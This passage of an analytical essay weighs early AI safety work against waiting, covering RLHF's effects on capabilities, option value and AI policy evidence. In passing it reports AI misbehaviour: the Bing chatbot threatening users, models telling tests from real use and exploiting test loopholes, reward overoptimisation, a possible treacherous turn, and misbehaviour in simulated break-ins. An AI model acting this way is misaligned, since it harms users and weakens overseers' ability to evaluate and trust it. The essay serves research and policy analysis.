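He expects this to cause trouble in 2027 because of *AI 2027*, a famous scenario that describes very rapid progress towards superintelligence. It was meant as an illustration, but many news outlets reported it as a precise prediction. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it and is a leading believer in short timelines, thinks 2027 will probably pass without AI matching top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He gives a 27% chance that this will happen by 2028 and a 10% chance that it will take until after 2050, with a median of 2030.

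Ord's median estimate for when AI that transforms the world will arrive is 2038. He fears that if such AI arrives in 2035 or later, people who warned about AI may have lost much of their influence by the time they need it.

That loss could cancel the benefit of early work. Suppose a programme adds 10,000 researcher-years to the 100,000 that other people would do before the deadline. If its publicity includes a date that proves wrong, and the embarrassment reduces the other work by a tenth, the programme has added no net research. If the other work falls by a fifth, less safety research gets done than if the programme had never existed.

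Research carries little of this risk. A mathematician who studies wireheading does not have to predict when anyone will build a machine that wireheads. Forecasters can also give a range, as Ord does, with a 10% chance of transformative AI within three years. The risk is greater for campaigns, because a politician is more likely to act on "by 2027" than on "next year, or perhaps six presidential terms from now".

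False alarms don't seem to have been the usual mistake in recent years. Todd found that nearly everyone had underestimated the latest 18 months of progress, and over five years the average forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, fell from about 50 years until AGI to about five. But people who named a year that was too early may still lose credibility, because listeners may remember one famous miss better than many forecasts that were too late.

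### RLHF and the chatbot boom

Early work can do more serious harm if it speeds up the development of dangerous AI. Critics most often cite reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI and others developed partly as safety research.

The method has three main steps:

1. People compare several answers from a model and say which they prefer.
2. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict those preferences.
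3. Developers train the first model by trial and error to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

The second step matters because human judgment is expensive. Once the reward model can imitate that judgment, developers can score far more answers than people could read.

Paul Christiano, who did much of the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI, first wrote about the idea in 2015. Most researchers he spoke to thought training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they weren't interested in what would go wrong if someone did it. He wanted to get the basic method working, see how it failed, and then work on remedies, such as using AI to help people judge difficult answers. OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its release in November 2022.

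Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defended the work, arguing that researchers cannot make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have implemented simple solutions and watched them fail. He thought RLHF mattered little to AI companies' profits at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that somebody would have developed the method eventually. He guessed that everything he did at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, including early language-model training, made powerful AI arrive perhaps a few days sooner.

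Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. He argued that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft, and that this had done as much for capability research as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano gave more credit to ChatGPT's free and simple chat interface. The public had not realised how good language models had become, and he thought another product would soon have shown them.

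Soon afterwards, in February 2023, Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that called itself Sydney and threatened some of its users. Habryka cited an outside guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and concluded that RLHF could determine whether a company can sell a product. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, since older models without RLHF did not repeat themselves as much as Sydney did. The episode is weak evidence because how Microsoft trained the chatbot was itself a guess.

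Their estimates eventually came closer together. Christiano thought the release of ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by between one and four weeks, and Habryka thought it was nearer 8 to 16. Whether that is a lot depends on how much safety work people lose at the end. Suppose the deadline was ten years away, and each tenfold increase in total safety work adds 20 percentage points to the chance of success, as in the earlier example based on Cotton-Barratt's model. An earlier deadline then lowers the chance of success by the following number of points:

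| AI arrives sooner by | If the field stays the same size | If the field doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 4 weeks | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 8 weeks | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| 16 weeks | 0.27 | 0.93 |

The loss is greater in a growing field because the missing weeks come at the end, when the most people are working. The $2 billion programme in the earlier example raised the chance of averting catastrophe by 0.3 points. On Christiano's estimate, the release of ChatGPT lowered that chance by less than the programme raised it. On Habryka's estimate, the reduction was between half and three times the programme's gain.

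RLHF caused only part of this, and the boom had benefits too. The number of people working on AI safety nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, and ChatGPT was surely one reason. That growth could easily make up for a few lost weeks, though it is impossible to tell how many of the newcomers would have joined anyway.

Another commenter objected that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because other people would have developed it anyway, or did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano replied that doing something sooner can be valuable even if somebody else would have done it later. He also said that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against a project's benefits before the project can be called harmful overall. Both replies seem right, but the first applies to the harm too, since developers also got a commercially useful method sooner.

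In Christiano's view, the best argument against the impact of his early work was that it came too soon. Most of the follow-up research did not work well on models as capable as GPT-3 and seems to have started working only on later ones. He had expected it to become interesting with much smaller models, and was wrong by a factor of about 100. He could have studied something else until the models were ready. This is a good example of what Ord calls nearsightedness, even though Christiano was working on the right kind of system.

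RLHF may also make a given model more dangerous, apart from any effect on the pace of progress. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* repeats Christiano's story of an OpenAI model that learned to produce text with positive sentiment. The training went too far, and the model wrote about a wedding party whatever the prompt. The compendium cites this as a sign that reinforcement learning makes a model more goal-directed than one that only predicts text. Christiano suspected that equally useful models differed little in danger, but said that researchers would have to test this.

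### How fear of AI helped to found AI companies

Christiano thought the case against RLHF itself was weaker than the case against safety-minded people helping to train large language models at all. Critics make a similar complaint about the companies that build these models, because people worried about AI helped found or fund several of them.

DeepMind's founders included Shane Legg, who had long thought that advanced AI might destroy humanity. In 2010 he and Demis Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel through a conference run by the organisation now called MIRI, and Thiel became one of their first backers. Google bought the company in 2014. That year Elon Musk publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In 2015 Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI, partly because they feared what would happen if Google controlled the most powerful AI. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy,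 granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, hoping to influence its approach to safety. In 2021 a group of OpenAI employees who wanted more emphasis on safety left to start Anthropic.

Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in it, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing one of his harshest critics, so this is hardly a careful estimate, but he was in a good position to know why he started OpenAI.

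It is much harder to say how far these events sped up AI. Google had a large AI group by 2011, and Google researchers working on translation introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Better chips would have arrived anyway. In the argument about ChatGPT, Christiano complained that people tend to credit so many events with a large share of AI investment that the shares add up to far more than 100%. OpenAI probably did make Google move faster, but by the same reasoning, the founding of OpenAI, the invention of the transformer and the fall in computing costs can't each explain most of the progress.

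Even a modest speedup would cause a large loss. If these companies brought the deadline forward from ten years to nine, the assumptions behind the table imply a loss of 0.9 points in a field of constant size and 3 points in one that doubles every two years. The 3-point loss is ten times the gain from the example programme. But these companies have also done much of the best safety research, and without them the leading developer might have cared less about safety. Nobody can rerun history without these companies, so a confident estimate of their net effect in either direction is hard to defend.

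Some of this harm has already happened. The companies already compete, so another paper on how to inspect a model's internal workings will not start the race again. New companies founded in the name of safety, such as Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever started in 2024, could still add to the competition.

The history also suggests that the harm came more from publicity and money than from early technical research. Anyone who says that a technology could take over the world also tells ambitious people how powerful it would be. A technical paper on wireheading has less of this effect, because few investors read it and it does not help them build anything.

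### Safety that postpones failure

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that safety measures can do harm even when they work as intended. In their example, a rock climber who is certain to fall is four feet off the ground when she asks for chalk to improve her grip. A kind observer should refuse, because the chalk would help her climb higher and she would die in the fall instead of breaking a few bones.

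The argument about AI has the same form:

- Failure is certain. By failure they mean an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
- The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
- Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure.

If people should not do what they expect to make things worse, then they should not provide the safety measures. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle and challenge anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which assumption is false. They don't object to ordinary precautions such as sterilising a scalpel, which does not lead to more dangerous scalpels.

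Suppose the first disaster would kill 50,000 people without safety measures, while with them it would either be prevented altogether or come later and kill 5 million. The measures would save lives on balance only if they were more than 99% likely to prevent the disaster.

The assumption that failure is certain is the easiest to doubt. It holds if the risk never falls. If the chance of disaster is 10% every year, the chance of avoiding one for 20 years is 12%. But if the risk starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance that a disaster ever happens is about 19%.

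Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI grows more powerful while the risk falls. If the possible damage doubles every year while the risk halves, the expected damage stays the same, so safety has to improve faster than power grows for the expected damage to fall. They doubt that it can, because every safety measure depends on fallible programmers, regulators and equipment. Each step closer to perfection is also harder than the last, just as a smaller bullseye is harder for a darts player to hit, while doing damage takes no such precision. They also don't think it is enough for AI to improve safety as fast as it adds to the danger, because the balance between the two will fluctuate, and the later it tips the wrong way, the more damage will follow.

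These are reasons to think that near-perfect safety is difficult, but they don't come close to showing that failure is certain. If the worst outcome is that everyone dies, the damage also has an upper limit, and once it reaches that limit, any reduction in risk is a gain. The paper acknowledges this in a footnote, but adds that an AI might do worse than kill everyone. Two of its three authors have since been more open to the possibility of success. Replying to critics in December 2025, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe successful alignment as one way humanity might survive powerful AI, although they doubt it will happen. Humanity could survive a disaster that kills 10,000 people, but not disasters that keep getting worse without end.

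Another reply is that people should care about all the failures, not just the first. The philosophers give an example in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving the village is obviously right, even though it makes the first successful attack fifteen times as deadly. The philosophers accept this reply, but they point out that with AI the later disasters are not fixed in advance. A small early disaster might make people more careful, and AI that seems safe might attract more money and bring the final disaster closer.

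Whether to prevent a small failure therefore depends largely on how people would respond to it. If developers would carry on as before, the larger disaster comes anyway, and preventing the small one saves lives. If the failure would lead to strict controls, the argument for allowing it is strong even if that effect is uncertain. Suppose a disaster that kills 50,000 people would lower the later chance of extinction by one percentage point, saving 80 million lives in expectation. Few people would accept that they should let the disaster happen, and there are better ways to get a warning. The break-ins of 2026 gave developers a detailed one without killing anyone, and deliberate tests can do the same.

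Other measures reduce the damage from a failure, as a safety net does for a falling climber. In AI these would include limits on what a system can reach if it misbehaves. The philosophers reply that such measures may also change when failures happen, and that spreading failures out over time can raise the expected damage. If damage grows with the square of time, a failure that is certain to happen in year 10 does 100 units of damage, but an equal chance of failure in year 5 or year 15 does 125 on average. They concede that some measures, like handles fixed to the rock, both prevent falls and soften them, and might make it worth climbing higher.

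In a short online discussion of the paper by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, one reader asked whether it assumed its conclusion, and another admitted that the criticism applied to their own alignment methods. A third pointed out that Yudkowsky and others most want a halt to AI development. A halt is more like telling the climber to come down, and the argument gives no reason against it. The argument also barely applies to early theoretical work that nobody has yet built into a system, since a method that developers do not use cannot keep them developing more powerful AI. It applies best to methods that make the next, more powerful model acceptable to release.

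### Benefits that people have to wait for

If safety work slows AI down, people wait longer for any benefits, and some die while they wait. Bostrom (2026) weighs these deaths in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that stayed under control could cure most of what kills them. He therefore compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery rather than, as is more common, to Russian roulette.

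In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence succeeds, their risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old and stays there, which gives them about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Let *x* be the chance of failure. Launching immediately increases life expectancy when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would fall to 33%.

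Bostrom also asks how long people should wait before launching while safety improves. In most of his cases, the best wait is a few years at most. If safety is improving very fast, the risk soon becomes small and there is no need to wait longer, while if it is hardly improving, waiting achieves little. Long delays make sense mainly when the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly but steadily.

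About 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of everyone alive. If superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, then by a rough calculation, delaying it by a year has to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to save more of the people now living than die because of the delay. A good year of safety research might well lower the risk that much, but a pause in which nobody learned much would not.

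Bostrom showed in 2003 that if future generations also count, a small reduction in extinction risk can justify even a very long delay. His simplest 2026 model leaves out those generations and the possibility that medicine improves substantially without superintelligence. A later version of the model includes this medical progress, which makes longer delays more attractive.

This is not an objection to early safety research, because Bostrom's models are about when to launch and take the speed of safety progress as given. A research programme increases that speed, so launching on any given date becomes less risky. More research can sometimes lengthen the best delay, because waiting becomes worthwhile once safety is improving at a reasonable pace, but people can still launch on the original date.

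The exceptions are the kinds of safety work that do slow development. A licence or a compulsory test may hold up a useful system along with a dangerous one. Research can also cause a delay if it uncovers a danger and a developer stops as a result. In that case, people choose the delay with better information, and they can weigh it then against the lives that would be lost by waiting.

### Costs that grow with the stakes

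A year of safety work costs about $1.85 billion whether the catastrophe would kill 10 million people or everyone alive. The work also takes up the same amount of people's careers in either case. If an early start had no other downsides, the asymmetry argument would become stronger as the stakes rose.

Lost credibility, faster capability research and safety measures that only postpone a failure do more harm as the stakes rise, because each can make the catastrophe more likely or more severe. These are the ways the harm term *q* could be large. The harm from delay depends instead on how much good AI would do if it went well. Research that names no date, gives developers little help in building stronger models and leaves the launch date alone avoids most of the harms that grow with the stakes, unlike a campaign built around a particular year or a new company that promises to build the same machines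 more safely.

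## Waiting for better evidence

Someone who accepts that starting late has serious consequences may still want to wait, because people will know more about AI in a few years. Hanson's case for waiting rests partly on this. People may waste the money they spend today, and they won't get it back, but they may not get back a lost chance to prevent a catastrophe either. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value", and their results favour waiting in some cases and acting at once in others.

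### Irreversible losses and irreversible spending

The idea came out of arguments about wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied irreversible development. According to a reading list from Syracuse University's Maxwell School, they found that if people are unsure how much they will value a natural area in the future, they should convert it to other uses more slowly.

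Suppose a dam in a valley would be worth 10 this decade and 10 the next. The untouched valley is worth 4 this decade, and next decade it will be worth either nothing or 24, with equal probability. Building now yields 20, while preserving the valley for good yields 16 on average, so building looks better. But people who wait ten years can see what the valley is worth before deciding whether to build. They get 4, plus an even chance of 10 from a late dam or 24 from the valley, for an average of 21. Comparing only the first two options leaves out the value of being able to decide later, which is lost if the dam is built now. The economist Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

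Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In one of their examples, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today, and next year the price will change permanently to $300 or $100, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $600 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773, so the firm should wait even though building now would be profitable.

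Both sides of the argument about AI can use this reasoning. People who want evidence before governments restrict AI see the restriction as the factory, an expense that people may regret, while those who want evidence before a company releases a more powerful model see the release as the dam. AI also differs from the valley, which stays as it is if nobody acts, because AI companies keep building while everyone else waits.

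Climate policy has both kinds of irreversibility, since power stations last for decades and carbon dioxide stays in the air for longer. Hammitt, Lempert and Schlesinger (1992), in *A sequential-decision strategy for abating climate change*, compared two ways of spending the decade from 1992 to 2002. A moderate start relied on saving energy. An aggressive start also switched to other fuels. After 2002, both followed whatever path would keep warming below a chosen limit at the least cost. Which start was cheaper depended on that limit and on how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide:

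| Warming if carbon dioxide doubles | The moderate start is cheaper if the limit is above |
|---|---|
| 4.5 °C | 2.9 °C |
| 2.5 °C | 2.1 °C |
| 1.5 °C | 1.5 °C |
| 0.5 °C | 0.9 °C |

With a limit of 2 °C, for example, the aggressive start is cheaper in the first two rows and the moderate start is cheaper in the last two. A slow start probably costs more when the limit is tight because it leaves so much to do afterwards. The result doesn't support doing nothing, since even the moderate policy began in 1992.

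Two of the three researchers then recommended a middle course. Lempert and Hammitt (1993), in *Global warming, let's take this decade to prepare*, argued that research on cleaner technology, institutional reform and technical aid to developing countries mattered more in the near term than binding emissions targets. This was sensible advice if governments used the decade well, since an option to act later is worth little if nobody uses it. By 2003, though, the world was emitting more carbon dioxide than in 1993, and the first treaty with binding targets had still not come into force.

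### A two-stage example

Suppose that acting now costs 10 and is certain to prevent a loss of 100, but the danger is real with a probability of only 0.3. People who wait will find out whether it is real. If it is, they can spend the same 10 then, and the late effort works with probability *s*. The expected costs are:

Act now: 10

Wait: 0.3 × (10 + 100 × (1 − *s*))

If a late effort always works, waiting costs 3 on average, which is 7 less than acting now, because there is a 70% chance that nobody has to spend the 10. If a late effort works only half the time, waiting costs 18 on average, which is 8 more than acting now. The two choices cost the same when *s*, the chance that a late effort works, is about 0.77.

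More generally, let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *C* the cost of acting and *L* the loss. The break-even value of *s* is:

*s* = 1 − (1 − *p*)·*C* / (*p·L*)

With *C* at 10, waiting is better only if a late effort works more often than this:

| Chance that the danger is real | Loss of 100 | Loss of 1,000 | Loss of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 91% | 99.1% |
| 0.3 | 77% | 97.7% | 99.77% |
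| 0.6 | 93% | 99.3% | 99.93% |

An early effort may also fail, so the choice depends on how much more likely it is to work than a late one. In the example, acting now is better if the difference is more than 23 percentage points. This is the earlier condition that *p·d·L* must exceed *c*, where *d* is the difference and *c* is (1 − *p*)·*C*, the amount that people expect to save by waiting.

In the example, acting costs a tenth of the possible loss, which fits an expensive policy much better than a research programme. If the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, acting would cost $10 trillion, which might be the price of holding back a valuable technology for years. For the $2 billion programme, the same formula requires a gap of only about one in 21,000. Option value can therefore be a good reason to postpone a costly restriction, but hardly ever to postpone cheap research that has a real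 chance of helping.

The example also makes waiting look better than it usually is, because it assumes that the evidence will be conclusive. If the evidence reveals only 90% of real dangers and people do nothing about the rest, the break-even value of *s* rises from 0.77 to 0.84. At 80%, it rises to 0.93. Below about 74%, waiting is worse than acting now even if a late effort always succeeds. The extreme case is a danger that gives no warning, such as Bostrom's treacherous turn.

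People also have to respond when the evidence arrives. If there is only an 80% chance that governments or companies would make a late effort, and that effort would work 90% of the time, *s* is 0.72 and waiting is the worse choice.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments face this choice when they write rules for AI. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The report doesn't recommend either course.

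Evidence is slow to arrive partly because tests of a model before its release poorly predict what it will do in use. In one study, language models that researchers had trained to sound warm were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make certain errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models. Companies also keep much of what they know private, including their training data and the results of their internal tests. As long as they do, waiting gives lawmakers less new evidence than it gives the companies.

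The evidence could even get worse with time. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. Dangerous abilities could then go unnoticed before release. In the two-stage example, waiting would expose a smaller share of real dangers just as the models became more capable of doing damage.

Acting early can also produce rules that partly miss their target. Several governments decide which models need extra checks by how much computing power developers use to train them. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it use more computing power while it answers, so a model below the training threshold may be as capable as one above it. But waiting for the technology to settle would not solve the problem, because the best systems improve from month to month, while major legislation usually takes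 years.

Companies have tried to deal with this by deciding in advance how they will respond. In an "if-then" commitment, a developer promises to add certain safeguards if tests show that a model has a particular dangerous ability. For example, if a model could meaningfully help a novice make biological weapons, the developer would tighten security and monitor how the model is used. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and many of these include such commitments.

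Such a promise is a planned way of waiting. It lets developers delay paying for safeguards until they seem necessary, and it makes people less likely to argue about what the evidence means when it arrives. It works only if the tests find the danger and the safeguards are ready. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, and they applied the stronger safeguards anyway. That was better than waiting for proof because it put the burden of uncertainty on the developer. But the frameworks typically set no numerical limit on risk, outsiders have done little to check compliance, and a study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept them unevenly.

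### The dangers Google DeepMind leaves for later

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is unusually explicit about which dangers the company works on now and which it does not. It starts with a presumption in favour of waiting. Shah and colleagues argue that premature rules often backfire, and note that airline deregulation brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe. For most risks, they would mostly "observe and mitigate", which means that a company releases a technology in stages, watches for harm and then adds measures aimed at the problems it finds.

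Waiting for better evidence doesn't work for harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, because people must prevent even the first one. During the Manhattan Project, scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere. They couldn't safely test this by setting one off, so they had to rule it out by theoretical analysis.

Shah and colleagues still postpone work on some severe dangers. If they can foresee how AI would acquire the abilities behind a danger, they look for measures against it now. Otherwise they leave it until there is more evidence, which may show that the worry was unfounded or suggest a better approach. They put off three main topics:

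- goal drift, in which a model learns so much while it is running that its goals change
- AI systems that directly edit their own weights, the numbers that store what they have learned
- new dangers specific to superintelligence

DeepMind adds that safety measures are much easier to design when people know how an ability will arise. This is Ord's point about nearsightedness, applied to one danger at a time instead of to the whole field.

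Waiting for better evidence depends on an assumption called approximate continuity, which is that AI's general ability will rise without large jumps as developers put in more computing power, data and research effort. The assumption allows sudden improvements if they are not too large or too frequent and are limited to narrow skills. If it holds, people will notice a dangerous ability before it is strong enough to do severe harm, and they can start safety work then.

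The evidence for this is reasonably good. A 2021 search for sudden leaps in the history of technology found that they were rare, though several matched more than a century of earlier progress. For language models, researchers can predict average scores on broad sets of tasks from the scores of models trained with a tenth of the computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Such predictions can rule out a leap from useless to expert across a broad set of tasks, but a model forecast to score 45% could still score 60%, which matters if a danger begins there.

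A bigger difficulty, as Shah and colleagues point out, is that the assumption does not cover time. Suppose a danger becomes visible when models use a hundredth of the computing power that will make it real. If developers increase the computing power they use for training fourfold each year, the rate the paper cites, people have 3.3 years to respond. If AI-run research made overall inputs grow a hundredfold in a year, people would have one year, even though ability never jumped relative to the inputs. DeepMind's answer is that safety research must speed up too, with AI doing more of it.

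Some of the evidence has also changed since April 2025. One reason for deferring work on goal drift was that AI lagged well behind people at learning new things while it worked, and seemed likely to keep lagging. Another was that current designs seemed to limit long chains of reasoning. METR's time horizons have since grown from about an hour to 27 hours. This suggests that the abilities behind goal drift are closer than they looked, though completing a long task doesn't show that a model's goals will drift. Shah and colleagues wrote that people should keep monitoring how well AI learns while it works. Deferral depends on that monitoring, and on somebody being willing to take a danger off the deferred list.

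### Who benefits from a demand for proof

In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the dangers of advanced AI, saying that the state's approach must be based on "empirical evidence and science". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that evidence is indispensable, but argue that too high a standard of proof can make it harder to get. If regulators must prove harm before they can require companies to disclose anything, they may never get the information they need to prove it.

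They give several reasons why the existing evidence is misleading about the risks, starting with selective disclosure. Microsoft never published a report on the Bing chatbot's threats, so Christiano and Habryka had to argue from a guess. Lawyers also advise companies to be careful about putting dangers in writing, since an engineer's email may help the other side in court. A company that keeps no record of a problem can then truthfully say it has little evidence of one.

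A clean record can mislead too. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues write that this record contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. Nine successes in a row are good evidence against a fault that destroys the shuttle on half its flights, but there would still be a 39% chance of them with a fault that destroys it on one flight in ten.

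The argument from history is more one-sided. The tobacco and fossil-fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation, and Casper and colleagues quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". But all their main cases, which also include acid rain and the ozone layer, turned out to be real dangers. Nobody can judge a standard of proof only by the cases in which it was too strict. Waiting for better evidence would have been right in 1976, when the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and the vaccine appears to have given several hundred of them a paralysing illness.

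They also found that five of the seventeen people who wrote a well-known article calling for evidence-based AI policy had ties to AI companies that the article did not disclose. This is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. The article proposed a high standard of proof only for "highly committal" policies, which is close to the conclusion of the two-stage example.

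Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more fundamental objection. In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, as quoted by Casper and colleagues, they say that estimating the probability of catastrophe from advanced AI is "not meaningful" because "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions". If that is right, the 0.3 in the example is made up, and a government has no good way to justify burdens it imposes on people because of that number.

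The 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* calls a risk speculative if further observation might show that it was zero all along. Its example is an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and more measurements settled the question. The essay predicts that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to learn. In the meantime, it favors resilience, meaning measures that help society withstand harm from many sources, over drastic restrictions based on a particular story about superintelligence.

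This is a strong case against the restrictions, particularly those that would concentrate control of AI in a few hands, but a weaker one against early research. A policymaker without a reliable probability still has to choose, and in the two-stage example doing nothing is better only if the danger is unlikely or a late response would usually work. Better evidence can also depend on early work. Astronomers settled the question about the asteroid within months because they already had telescopes searching the sky for such objects. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to support research that reduces uncertainty about AI, so they don't oppose all early work.

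### Learning from time and learning from use

Economists have modeled how fast people should adopt a technology while they are still learning about its harms. The results depend on how the learning happens.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), assume that people learn about the risks over time. They find that adoption should be gradual, typically starting slowly and speeding up later. If the potential damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, adoption should be slower when the technology improves faster. Although a better technology is worth having sooner, it could also do more damage, so it is more valuable to learn about the danger before people depend on it. Companies that don't pay for all the harm they cause will adopt the technology too fast.

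Joshua Gans reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025), by assuming that people learn about harms from using AI. If nobody uses it, a regulator who waits a year will know no more about its harms than before. This generally favours faster adoption, so that problems appear sooner and people can respond. The case is stronger if they can reverse the adoption.

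Both assumptions hold for some of the harms of AI. People could learn how chatbots affect lonely users only after many lonely users had chatbots, and a company can change or withdraw a harmful chatbot. Gans's argument works well for such harms but badly for an irreversible loss of control, because the use that revealed the danger might also cause the catastrophe. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption is also too optimistic in that case, since people who only wait learn little about machines that do not exist.

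A regulator may not know how evidence about a technology's dangers will emerge. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, cites a result by Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) for this situation. A regulator who wants to do as well as possible in the worst case, however the evidence arrives, should set a speed limit that adapts over time. A fixed date for full release would not have this advantage. Because the result concerns the worst case, a regulator with good reason to expect one kind of learning may be able to do better.

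Safety research can produce evidence without waiting or wide adoption, so neither of the two adoption models describes it directly. Anthropic, for example, measured how often its models misbehaved in a simulated version of the 2026 break-ins, which put no more companies at risk.

### Research now and binding rules later

Research changes the terms of the two-stage example. Suppose that a late effort would work half the time, so that waiting costs 18. Preparatory research costs 2 and raises the success rate of a late effort to 90%. The cost of doing the research and then waiting is:

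2 + 0.3 × (10 + 100 × 0.1) = 8

This is less than the total of 10 for acting at once. People who do the research keep the option to wait, and they lose less if the danger proves real. The value of waiting can therefore be a reason to favour early research. If the research raised the success rate only to 55%, the total would be 18.5, and the research would not be worth doing.

Binding rules can make waiting the better choice, because adopting a rule that governments won't repeal removes a later option, as building the dam does. Suppose that a restriction does 10 units of damage, and that if the danger proves unreal, governments fail to repeal it and it does another 20. Acting now then does 24 units of damage on average instead of 10, and waiting is better whenever a late effort works more than 30% of the time.

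Some rules are much easier to undo than others. President Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than fifteen months before President Trump overturned it in January 2025. A law that expires unless legislators renew it would also let them change course, though it may expire just when people need it. A treaty is harder to leave, and an industry that has spent heavily on complying with a rule may lobby to keep it as a barrier to new competitors.

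Casper and colleagues make a related distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They think ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules. They list fifteen objectives for process rules, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the fifteen, and the United States had adopted only one, a government institute for AI safety.

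They call the cost of requiring a few extra companies to register "practically negligible". That seems right for registration, but less so for an independent assessment of every advanced model, which takes time and skilled people. They also respond to the worry that disclosure will lead to tighter rules later. If it does, they say, people will have adopted those rules because the information persuaded them. California has since adopted disclosure rules through SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047. The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Bengio and colleagues think it is too early to tell whether such laws have reduced any risk.

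Research isn't always easy to reverse either. A laboratory can close a project and move its staff, but it can't withdraw a method once other people have read about it. If a safety technique might also help developers build more powerful systems, as RLHF did, researchers may have good reason to delay publishing it until they know more about how others would use it. In the meantime, they can still do the work and share it with a few people who can check it.

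## Leaving the work to later AI systems

The strongest argument today for waiting is that AI may soon do safety research faster and better than people can. Automated safety research, done largely by AI systems, might then far exceed what human researchers had done before.

In the earlier example from Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic model, 10,000 extra researcher-years raised the chance of solving alignment by 21 percentage points if everyone else did 1,000, but by only about 0.17 points if everyone else did 500,000. Under this model, the early work would lose more than 99% of its value if AI supplied most of those 500,000 researcher-years in the last year or two before the deadline.

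Early work could still be worth adding. If the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a 0.17-percentage-point reduction in its probability is worth about $170 billion, while the 10,000 researcher-years cost $2 billion. AI would have to do far more of the work for the programme to only break even. If the hardest plausible version of alignment needs a billion researcher-years, AI would have to do about 27 million of them before the deadline.

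Swamping is a bigger problem for someone with a fixed budget. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, put the cost of running an AI researcher at about $4 an hour, not counting the chips for its experiments. They paid their human researchers $150 an hour. On tasks the AI does equally well, a funder who saved $150 a few years ago can now buy about 37 hours of research instead of one.

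### What a superintelligence could take over

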